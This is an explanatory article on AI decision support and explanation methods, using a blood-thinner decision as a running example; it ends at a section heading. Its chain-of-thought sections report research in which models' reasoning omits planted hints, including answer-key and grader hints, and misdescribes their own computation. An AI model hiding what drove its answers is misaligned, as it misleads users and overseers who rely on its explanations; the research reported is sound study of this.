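# AI that explains, shows consequences and teaches: design goals for decision support and the evidence for them

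## What AI can give a decision-maker besides a recommendation

Decision support is any system that helps a person make a decision but leaves the decision to them. Examples include a printed risk table and software that estimates a patient's chance of a stroke. Most AI decision support offers a recommendation, which is the option or answer the AI puts forward. Researchers call it a prediction when the task is to classify or estimate something. Many systems add an explanation, which is anything the user sees as the reason for the AI's output. Designers can also aim to explain the person's situation, forecast what each option would lead to, and leave the person more skilled for the next decision.

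Suppose a doctor has just found atrial fibrillation in a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure. In this common disorder, the upper chambers of the heart beat chaotically, and clots can form there and travel to the brain. The man has to choose whether to take a blood thinner, or anticoagulant, which would lower his risk of stroke but raise his risk of serious bleeding.

A recommendation would fill one line of the screen, either "start the drug" or "don't start the drug". Software could derive it from a points score. *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines* (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024) describes the European version. High blood pressure, diabetes, heart failure, vascular disease and an age of 65 to 74 each add one point, while an earlier stroke and an age of 75 or over each add two. The guideline is to take an anticoagulant at two points and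 to consider it at one. This man has one point, so the recommendation would leave the decision open.

He would learn from an explanation of his situation that untreated atrial fibrillation raises the risk of a clot-caused stroke about fivefold, that his one point comes from his blood pressure, and that the risk remains on days when he has no symptoms. This differs from a reason for the AI's output, such as "recommended because of your blood pressure". He could use the explanation of his situation even if the software recommended nothing.

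A consequence display forecasts what would follow from each option open to a person and shows how uncertain the forecast is. One example is Mayo Clinic's *Anticoagulation Choice*, an online tool that a patient and clinician go through together. It shows how many of 100 similar people will have a stroke within five years with and without an anticoagulant, and how many more will need emergency treatment for bleeding because they take it. The tool then drafts a note for the medical record that leaves the chosen treatment blank.

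As a lesson for the next case, the AI might tell the patient that he will gain a second point on his 65th birthday, even if his health hasn't changed, and should reconsider the decision then. It might teach his doctor that the type of atrial fibrillation, and whether the heart has returned to a normal rhythm, don't affect the need for the drug. A system designed to teach would then give the doctor a new patient's case without offering help, because only unaided work shows whether the doctor has gained the skill.

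None of these four screens requires AI; a doctor can add up the score by hand. A model trained on patient records could replace the score with a finer estimate, and a large language model (an AI trained on text) could write the explanation in plain language, but the patient would still face the same choice.

### The parts of a decision

Breaking the decision into parts helps show what each screen contributes. The psychologist J. Frank Yates did this after a student asked him whether she should have an Indian or an American marriage, and he found that decision theory had almost nothing to offer her. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *J. Frank Yates and a Decision-Making Theory for the Real World*, he collected accounts of decisions that the research literature could not explain, and borrowed from the flowcharts that American accident investigators use to trace the causes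 of plane crashes. He identified ten issues that every decision settles, "even if it is by default".

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, starts from the version that Yates published with Georges Potworowski in 2012. The ten issues are the need for a decision, the mode of deciding, the resources to invest in it, the options, the possible outcomes, the judgement of which outcomes will happen, their value to the people affected, the trade-offs, the acceptability of the choice to others, and its implementation. Miller draws five criteria for good decision support from this list and adds a sixth of his own:

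- **Options.** Support should help to identify the courses of action and narrow them down. Mayo Clinic's tool covers warfarin, four newer drugs and taking nothing. For some patients there is also a procedure that closes off the pouch of the heart where most of the clots form. Joglar and colleagues (2024), in *2023 Guideline for the Diagnosis and Management of Atrial Fibrillation*, the American guideline, report only one decision aid that included it.
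- **Possibilities.** These are the outcomes that could follow from each option: a disabling stroke, a milder one, a bleed that needs emergency treatment.
- **Judgement.** Support should help the person judge which of those outcomes are most likely.
- **Value.** This is how good or bad each outcome would be for the people it touches.
- **Trade-offs.** Here the person weighs the outcomes against each other. Daily life enters too, since warfarin requires regular blood tests and a consistent diet, while drugs that reverse the newer anticoagulants are harder to come by.
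- **Understandable.** The user should be able to tell how and why the tool works, and when it fails.

Miller rates several designs against these criteria, and the first two rows below are his ratings. In those rows, "partly" for possibilities and judgement means that the user learns only about the recommended option. The other two rows apply his criteria to the blood-thinner screens.

| Support | Options | Possibilities | Judgement | Value | Trade-offs | Understandable |
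|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | no | partly | partly | no | no | no |
| Recommendation with an explanation | no | partly | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Explanation of the situation | no | partly | partly | no | no | partly |
| Consequence display | partly | yes | yes | no | partly | no |

The table has no row for the lesson because a lesson does little for the decision at hand. If it works, it improves the person's own judgement in later decisions. The ratings are based on reading designs, so they cover only the help a screen offers. An experiment is needed to establish whether anyone uses that help.

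Miller gives no approach a "yes" in the value column. Every approach he rates gets the same mark, including his own proposal, evaluative AI, in which the software supplies evidence for and against options that the person raises. Medical decision aids must meet a higher standard. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a Cochrane review, defines a patient decision aid as one that, at a minimum, states the decision, gives the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people clarify what matters to them.

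*A Web-Based Tool to Perform a Values Clarification for Stroke Prevention* (Dorsch, Flynn and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to do the last of these. The tool has a slider that runs from "avoiding a stroke" to "avoiding bleeding". As the user moves it, a pointer moves between "start anticoagulation" and "don't start anticoagulation", while the displayed probability of a stroke stays the same. The recommendation therefore depends on how strokes are weighed against bleeds, even in a tool that prints "start anticoagulation" without a slider. In that case, the designers chose the weighting and the patient cannot see it.

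Plain forecasts of consequences give a person what they need to make a value judgement, but they can also bias that judgement. Dorsch and colleagues argue that rows of figures for strokes and bleeds may lead people to treat the two as about equally bad, although the medical consequences of a stroke are usually far worse.

### Decision quality and reliance

Decision quality is how good the final human decision is. When a task has a right answer, accuracy measures decision quality. For example, a biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. The man with one point has no right answer to check his choice against, so the measure is how well the choice fits his informed values. *Measuring decision quality* describes this for breast cancer treatment as the extent to which patients are informed and receive treatments that match their goals. A patient who understood the risks, chose the drug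 and later had a bleed may still have made a good decision.

Researchers can measure the quality of a decision. In *Effect of an in-consult patient decision aid on decisional quality and involvement*, a trial with patients who had severe arthritis of the hip or knee, each patient answered five factual questions, such as how many of 100 people have less pain after a hip replacement. Patients who scored above 60% counted as "well informed". The researchers then compared the treatment each patient preferred with the one they received. A decision counted as good only if the patient was well informed and the two treatments matched. Patients who were unsure of their preference were counted as mismatches.

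Four more terms describe how people use AI output when a right answer exists. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. Discrimination is how well a person tells correct output from wrong output, which is separate from how often they accept it. Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

An invented example shows how these measures can differ. Suppose an AI sorts 100 skin lesions into melanoma and harmless and is right on 80. A doctor who accepts every answer also gets 80 right, with no under-reliance, complete over-reliance and no discrimination. A second doctor accepts 72 of the 80 right answers and only 4 of the 20 wrong ones. She agrees with the AI on only 76 lesions but gets 88 right, because there are two possible answers and rejecting a wrong one leaves her with the correct one. If she gets fewer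 than 80 right when working alone, the combination shows synergy, since it outperforms both her and the AI.

Researchers disagree about which cases should count when measuring reliance on AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found two main conventions, each used in ten studies. Suppose a doctor thinks a lesion is harmless, the AI wrongly agrees, and she keeps her answer. The older convention counts this as over-reliance, but the newer one excludes it because she would have made the same mistake without the AI. Researchers using the newer convention consider only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI and one of them was right. They measure whether the person switched when the AI was right and kept their answer when it was wrong. Figures for over-reliance from the two groups of studies are therefore not directly comparable.

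### The standard experiment

To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to compare four conditions on the same set of cases with known answers: the person alone, the AI alone, the person with the AI's prediction, and the person with the prediction and an explanation. They assign participants, ideally at random, to the three conditions that involve a person, and score the AI alone by counting its right answers. The table continues the invented example.

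| Condition | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 62% |
| AI alone | – | – | 80% |
| Person with prediction | 80% | 60% | 72% |
| Person with prediction and explanation | 90% | 70% | 78% |

A study with only the first and last conditions would report a 16-point gain from "explainable AI". Ten of those points come from the prediction, which is more accurate than the person's own guess and would help anyone who sometimes copied it. The third and fourth conditions differ only in the explanation, so its effect is the six-point gap between them. The AI-alone condition tests for synergy. There is none here, because the person scores 78% with the prediction and explanation while the AI alone scores 80%, so on accuracy alone the hospital would do better to let the AI decide.

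Even the six points need a second look. The explanation made people accept ten points more of everything, right and wrong alike, so their discrimination did not improve. Accuracy rose anyway because most of the AI's answers were right. With two possible answers,

accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*),

where *p* is the share of cases the AI gets right, *a* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *b* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. If *a* and *b* both rise by the same amount *d*, accuracy changes by *d* × (2*p* − 1). At *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 that is the six points. Had the experimenters picked cases on which the AI was right half the time, the same people with the same explanation would have shown no gain at all. A careful study therefore reports acceptance separately for right and wrong AI answers.

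When people see the AI's answer also matters. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer first, saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the AI changed the participant's mind. But Miller notes that asking for it is also a known way to make people think before they accept advice, so these experiments may understate over-reliance among people who see the AI's answer straight away. The results are also limited because the participants were laypeople in 20 of the 22 studies and the AI was simulated in seven.

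Researchers can also isolate the effect of one feature when a decision has no right answer. Dorsch and colleagues asked 673 adults aged 45 to 64 to imagine a new diagnosis of atrial fibrillation with high blood pressure. One group read text, another also saw a picture of the risk, and a third saw the picture and used the slider. Comparing the second and third groups shows the slider's effect, and their answers were almost the same. On a scale from 0 (definitely not take the drug) to 100 (definitely take it), they averaged 51.4 and 51.9. The text-only group averaged 58.3.

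### Why satisfaction, trust and felt understanding are not enough

The main outcome in that trial was confidence, measured with four yes-or-no questions on whether people felt sure, knew the benefits and risks, were clear about what mattered to them and had enough support. The share who answered yes to all four was 61.2% in the text group, 66.5% in the picture group and 67% in the slider group, differences small enough to be chance. The question about benefits and risks measures whether people think they know them, whereas the arthritis trial tested what people knew. Definitions collected in *Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* put feeling informed and feeling clear under "decision process", and actual knowledge and fit with the patient's goals under "decision quality".

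In Dorsch's study, some participants saw their risk as a gauge and others saw it as rows of icons. The two groups were about equally confident, but those with the gauge leaned less towards the drug (48.8 against 55.4). Their confidence therefore doesn't show which group leaned the right way.

Trust is similarly weak evidence. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly just because it agrees with them, and may rely on a system they don't much trust because they have no alternative. People's sense that they understand an AI is even weaker evidence. In an experiment Miller cites, people believed they had understood the AI from explanations that contained no useful information.

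People's preferences are also a poor guide to whether a design improves decisions. Miller once asked an audience of more than 100 whether they would prefer a friend who announces the right answer and defends it or one who comments on their own ideas, and all but three chose the second. That is a fair reason to build a system that works like the second friend, but it isn't evidence that the system improves decisions. In experiments by Buçinca and colleagues that Miller describes, the interfaces that reduced over-reliance the most were the ones participants liked least.

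## How explanations are produced and how faithful they are

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced an output. Software can generate explanations in very different ways, and some have little to do with that process. The explanations from the earliest medical programs were largely faithful because the programs printed their own steps. Faithfulness is much harder to establish when a language model writes the explanation.

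### Replaying the rules

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to diagnose blood infections and advise on antibiotics. It stored its knowledge as hundreds of if-then rules. One rule was that if an organism is round, stains gram-positive and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus. MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. It looked for rules that could identify the organism, then for the facts those rules needed, and it asked the doctor for any fact it couldn't work out.

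A doctor puzzled by a question from MYCIN could type WHY to see the rule the program was trying to apply. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first one's conclusion, and so on up to the overall goal. HOW worked in the other direction, listing the rules MYCIN had used to reach a conclusion. Acceptance was part of the aim from the start, since Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions.

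These explanations were faithful because they showed the rules the program had run, but they didn't justify those rules. MYCIN could print its rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing teeth and stains them. William Clancey, one of MYCIN's builders, argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that a rule linking findings to a diagnosis condenses a model of the disease, and that only the model can justify the rule. He had met the problem when he built GUIDON, a teaching program, on top of MYCIN and found that these explanations helped students surprisingly little.

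William Swartout's XPLAIN (1983) addressed the complaint by keeping the reasons behind a program's rules. Swartout supplied causal facts about a field and general principles of treatment, and XPLAIN wrote the advice program from them, recording each step. His example was digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous if the dose is even slightly too high. One principle was to check for any finding that makes a drug's dangerous effects more likely, and to lower the dose if it is present. XPLAIN combined this principle with the fact that high blood calcium makes digitalis more likely to disturb the heart's rhythm, and produced an instruction to ask about calcium. A doctor who asked why the program needed the calcium level therefore got the causal explanation as well as the rule.

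Both methods need people to write the knowledge down first. A model that learns from data has numerical weights instead of rules like MYCIN's, and printing the weights would explain nothing to a doctor, so designers have to work out an explanation from the model's behaviour.

### Sharing out the credit

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction. The best-known way of dividing it comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 asked how the members of a team should split what they win together. SHAP, a method from 2017, applies his answer to machine-learning models. The share of input *i* is

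φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where *n* is the number of inputs, *v*(*S*) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*, and the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is what input *i* adds when it joins the set. The first bracket weights that addition so that the result is the average over every order in which the inputs could arrive.

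Suppose a model forecasts strokes per 1,000 patients a year from blood pressure and age. It forecasts 10 with neither input, 16 with blood pressure alone, 12 with age alone and 22 with both.

| Order of arrival | Added by blood pressure | Added by age |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure, then age | 16 − 10 = 6 | 22 − 16 = 6 |
| Age, then blood pressure | 22 − 12 = 10 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Average (the share) | 8 | 4 |

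The shares add up to 12, the difference between 10 and 22. Removing blood pressure lowers the forecast by 10, from 22 to 12, although a reader might expect it to fall by only 8, blood pressure's share. The drop is larger because the two inputs reinforce each other, and the formula splits that joint effect evenly between them without showing that it exists. The shares also don't predict what treating blood pressure would do, since changing a model's input is different from treating the patient.

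The forecast with "neither input" also depends on which patients are used for comparison, because most models can't run with a blank and the software fills the gap with other patients' values. For the same man and the same model, being 62 may raise the forecast when he is compared with patients of all ages but lower it when he is compared with patients over 75. With 20 inputs there are more than a million sets to evaluate, so the software usually estimates the shares from a sample or uses shortcuts that suit one type of model. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the complicated model's outputs on cases close to the one in question, then uses the simple model to assign credit to each input.

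### The smallest change that flips the answer

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that would have changed the AI's output: "you would have got the loan if your income had been £10,000 higher". Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for it into a minimisation. Given a person's data *x*, a model *f* and a desired output *y*′, the software looks for the altered data *x*′ that minimises

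λ × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

The first term is large when the altered data miss the desired output, and the second is large when the altered data are far from the real person's data. The software raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. To calculate the distance *d*, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies in the data, then add up the results. The division makes inputs in different units, such as pounds and years, comparable.

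That division can change which explanation an applicant receives. Suppose a lender approves anyone with 100 points, an applicant has 90, each extra £1,000 of income adds one point, and each £1,000 of debt takes away two. She would be approved if she earned £10,000 more or owed £5,000 less. If incomes typically vary by £10,000 and debts by £2,000, the income change has a distance of 1 and the debt change 2.5, so the software reports the income change. If debts typically vary by £8,000, the debt change has a distance of about 0.6, so the software reports that instead. Both explanations are true of the model, and the software can confirm each one by running the altered data, which makes this method unusually easy to check. But a single counterfactual gives only one route to approval and doesn't show how the model weighs the other factors.

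### Similar cases and heat maps

Example-based explanations show the user other cases. A skin-lesion system might display the five training images whose internal representations are closest to that of the new image, with their biopsy results. Other versions show a typical member of the predicted class, or the training cases whose removal would have changed the prediction most. If the system classifies by a vote among the nearest past cases, showing those cases is faithful because they determine the prediction. Most neural networks don't classify this way, so showing similar cases is not necessarily faithful, and which cases count as similar depends on a measure the designer chose.

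Heat maps colour the parts of an image that mattered to a prediction. They can be made by covering one patch at a time and recording how far the prediction drops, or by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. A heat map can expose a bad reason for a right answer. One image classifier had learned to recognise horses from a copyright tag on the horse photographs, and a map can reveal this by highlighting the tag. Heat maps are less useful for showing why a region mattered. A doctor can't tell from a bright patch over a mole whether the network responded to the colour, the border or a ruler next to it.

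Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues erased that learning by replacing the trained weights with random ones, and found that certain popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those methods were mostly highlighting edges in the image.

### Explanations that a language model writes

A large language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers call this text a chain of thought when the model writes it before the answer, and a post-hoc explanation when the model writes it afterwards. In both cases the same network generates the text and the answer, and nothing in the process checks whether the text matches the computation behind the answer.

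*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from research that traced activity inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model used something like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features that calculate sums. But when researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the digits and carrying the one.

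Written explanations can be unfaithful partly because these networks do many things in parallel, while a written argument follows a single path. The networks also tend to have several routes to the same answer. In one test that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from the reasoning for a square root, and the model still answered 12. A model can also correct an error without saying so. For example, it might write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and later use the correct value, 13. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents faithfulness as a diagram in which the question should influence the answer through the written steps. If the question influences the answer without going through those steps, they can look plausible and still not represent the computation.

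According to Barez and colleagues, a faithful explanation only has to name the factors that made a causal difference and describe correctly how they fit together. Experimenters can test this by planting a factor themselves.

### Testing whether models disclose a hint

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic planted hints in multiple-choice questions to test whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, would mention them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the test used six kinds of hint and examined cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

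Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each kind of hint. Every hint pointed to a wrong option. When a model switched its answer to that option, another AI model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The reasoning did so for 69.7% of the 10,276 switched answers. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was not strongly linked to model size.

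| Hint in the question | Acknowledged in the reasoning |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The professor's hint is the closest to what happens in everyday decision support. A doctor who types "I think this is a melanoma, do you agree?" gives the AI a similar hint, and its explanation may list the lesion's features without mentioning her remark.

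DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the earlier one. Young gives three likely reasons: blunter hints, a possibly updated model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging a hint. The last is a large problem for the whole method, because the rate depends on whether the judge looks for a mention of the hint or an admission that it determined the answer. When Young used a second procedure, which began with a keyword search, the overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor's hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%.

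Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression. It could also be brevity, since the instructions asked for a single option and a one-letter answer leaves no room to mention the hint. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

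Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, as any summary of a vast computation is, rather than necessarily unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving the models more attempts and more room to write raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Their objection is a good reason not to read 25% as "faithful a quarter of the time". But an explanation that leaves out the deciding factor is still a poor guide for a user, however researchers classify it.

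Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found it on ordinary test questions, though less often in reasoning models. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning that eight models wrote when they gave opposite answers to 200 factual questions. Once framing phrases were removed, the texts for opposite answers were 96% as similar as texts for the same answer. Such similarity scores can miss a single decisive "not". But if most of the text would be the same for the opposite answer, reading it can do little to show a person whether the answer is right.

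### Useful without being proven faithful

Someone deciding whether to rely on a system may care more about what it will do next than about how it works inside. Researchers test explanations for counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output on an altered input. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested this with 28 student volunteers. Each trial showed a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer to it and an altered version of the question, such as "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" in place of "Could a cheetah outrun a car?". The volunteers predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered question, regardless of what they themselves believed, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They did this without an explanation in the first phase and with one written by GPT-4 in the second.

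Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The change in accuracy depended on how the researchers altered the question. Accuracy rose six points when they added background facts and fell slightly when GPT-3.5 wrote the new version. There were 100 questions for each of seven kinds of alteration, so the overall gain of two points is about 14 answers in 700. If the answers were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 2.6 points, so chance could easily produce it, and the rise in confidence is the clearer result.

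The volunteers' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, and misled when it made a persuasive point about a side issue. For example, one volunteer dropped a correct prediction about police officers because the explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions, and the models' accuracy improved far more than the volunteers', by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Much of that gain came from the models becoming more willing to guess. They could decline to answer, which counted as wrong, whereas the volunteers always had to choose. In one condition the weaker model's overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%.

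Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer stronger evidence that the explanations carry information, though again with AI predictors rather than people. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two heart patients who differ in age. They measured the gain as a share of the room for improvement:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

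A predictor whose accuracy rises from 70% to 79% has closed 30% of the gap to perfect accuracy. Across the 18 models, the share closed ranged from 11% to 37%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one such case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

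Better prediction still doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. In a second experiment, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The gain in prediction fell only from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models and from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. Most of the gain therefore didn't depend on the explanation coming from the model being explained, presumably because a sensible reason for an answer often resembles the rule behind it. Mayne and colleagues see the remaining two to four points as evidence that models have some access to their own workings. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested for the same advantage by training models to predict how edits to a question would change their own behaviour or another model's. They found that a model predicted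 its own behaviour no better than an outsider trained on the same data. The two tests differ enough that both results could be correct.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave an AI predictor three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none improved its predictions. Changing the question and running the model again did produce checkable explanations. Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed two of the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared once in 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake. Such an investigation costs one or two dollars. Karvonen and colleagues treat the resulting written explanation as possibly wrong or incomplete, and rely on the counts.

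## The theory of when an explanation improves a decision

For a single decision, the faithfulness of an explanation may matter less than whether the user can check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. If a mathematician guesses a result and proves it afterwards, the proof is not a faithful account of how she found the result, but a reader can still check it. A printout of a model's weights would be faithful but useless for checking a diagnosis.

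### Mazes and diagnoses

Suppose an AI reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone who sees only that answer must either trust it or search the maze herself. If the AI also draws the route, she can see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this with NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

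An unbroken line proves that a route exists, but if the line crosses a wall, the user learns only that this route fails and still has to search for another. A small change to the question can also make the drawing useless. If the maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, a line to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld expect that explanation to fail, but they expect an explanation to work if it draws the shortest route to each exit. Even then, the user would have to trust that each line was the shortest route.

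When people can verify answers, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who identifies 80% of images correctly and an AI that identifies only 10%. If she could recognise every right answer from the AI and did the rest herself, she would get 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right.

A diagnosis rarely allows this kind of check. A heat map may show a doctor that the AI responded to a mole's ragged border, but harmless moles can have ragged borders too, and she won't know whether this one is a melanoma until the biopsy. An explanation can sometimes reveal a serious error, as when a lung cancer classifier highlights a mark outside the lung. But wrong answers often come with plausible reasons. Even when a doctor spots a bad reason, the answer may still be right, so she has to make the diagnosis without relying on the AI. Forecasts are even harder to check, because nobody can know today whether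 a man will have a stroke within five years.

The same type of explanation can let people verify an AI's answer on one task but not on another. People can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, but they can't tell whether a film review is positive from highlighted praise alone, because the critic may later call the film terrible.

Fok and Weld compiled 29 tasks from earlier studies and judged that the explanations allowed verification in five. People working with the AI showed synergy in all five, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also showed it when given just the AI's prediction and a confidence score. This fits the argument well, but it isn't an independent test, because Fok and Weld classified the tasks after the results were available. Four of the five tasks involved answering questions and the fifth was a maze,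 so none was medical.

### The cost of checking

People don't always check an answer when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats over-reliance as a choice, often unconscious, between accepting the AI's answer, doing the task alone and using the explanation to check. People weigh the effort of each strategy against what a right answer is worth to them.

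In an invented example, a person earns 10 points for a right answer and loses points for effort: 1 for solving an easy maze, 5 for solving a hard one, 0.8 for checking a path drawn on the maze, and 2.5 for checking the same path written out as "left, up, right". The AI is right 80% of the time. In the other 20% of cases, a person who checks the path finds that it is broken and then solves the maze. Anyone who solves the maze or checks the path ends up with the right answer.

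| Task | Accept the answer | Solve it alone | Check the path first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, drawn path | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Hard maze, drawn path | 8 | 5 | 8.2 |
| Hard maze, written path | 8 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Hard maze, written path, double reward | 16 | 15 | 16.5 |

In the easy maze, the explanation adds nothing because checking the path is worth no more than solving the maze oneself. In the hard maze, a person without an explanation does best by accepting every answer, including the wrong ones, but a drawn path makes checking worthwhile. If the path is described in words instead, checking is no longer worthwhile unless the reward is also doubled. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict each of these effects on over-reliance, and that people will value an explanation more when the task is hard or the explanation is easy to read. In their first experiment, explanations reduced over-reliance only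 in the hardest mazes.

They suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking the AI's answer took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, to check an AI's calorie estimate for a meal against the meal's ingredient list, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

The cost-benefit account concerns whether people will check an AI's answer, but not whether checking can succeed, which is the subject of Fok and Weld's argument. In diagnosis, higher stakes may lead a doctor to study a heat map for longer, but the extra effort won't expose a wrong answer if the map looks as reasonable as it would for a right one.

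### Informing and persuading

An explanation that people can't use to check an answer may still change how often they accept it. The earlier formula gives the effect on their accuracy in a yes-or-no task: accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy. The figures below are illustrative.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (*a*) | Wrong answers accepted (*b*) | *d*′ | Accuracy if *p* = 0.8 | Accuracy if *p* = 0.6 |
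|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 50% | 0.67 | 70% | 65% |
| Persuasive | 85% | 70% | 0.51 | 74% | 63% |
| Informative | 85% | 30% | 1.56 | 82% | 79% |

The persuasive explanation raises accuracy when the AI is right 80% of the time and lowers it when the AI is right 60% of the time, although people respond to it the same way. In general, accuracy changes by *p* times the rise in *a*, minus (1 − *p*) times the rise in *b*. Here *a* rises by 10 points and *b* by 20, so the persuasive explanation helps only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. The informative explanation helps in both cases.

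The *d*′ column measures discrimination using signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. The theory assumes that each AI answer gives a person some impression of how convincing it is. Impressions of right answers and of wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves, and she accepts any answer above her threshold. The distance between the curves is

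*d*′ = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A *d*′ of zero means that she accepts right and wrong answers equally often.

An explanation that only lowers her threshold makes her more compliant and leaves *d*′ unchanged. If such an explanation raised *a* from 75% to 85%, it would raise *b* from 50% to about 64%. The persuasive explanation in the table raises *b* to 70%, so it also makes her slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

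When discrimination changes only slightly, whether a change appears can depend on whether it is measured by *d*′ or by the simple gap between *a* and *b*. In the earlier four-condition example, the explanation left the gap at 20 points but raised *d*′ from 0.59 to 0.76, because a step from 80% to 90% is larger in *z* than one from 60% to 70%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports the two rates separately for an experiment. Explanations in ordinary language raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. In a yes-or-no task with an AI that was right 80% of the time, those changes would add about 3.3 percentage points to accuracy. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations made participants better at telling right advice from wrong.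 The estimate for wrong advice is also imprecise, as the odds of overriding it could have fallen by as much as 31% or risen by as much as 20%.

An explanation can leave overall accuracy unchanged if it leads people to follow more of an AI's right recommendations but override fewer of its wrong ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results suggesting that this happened when people saw the AI's predicted outcomes.

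### Comparing people with an ideal user

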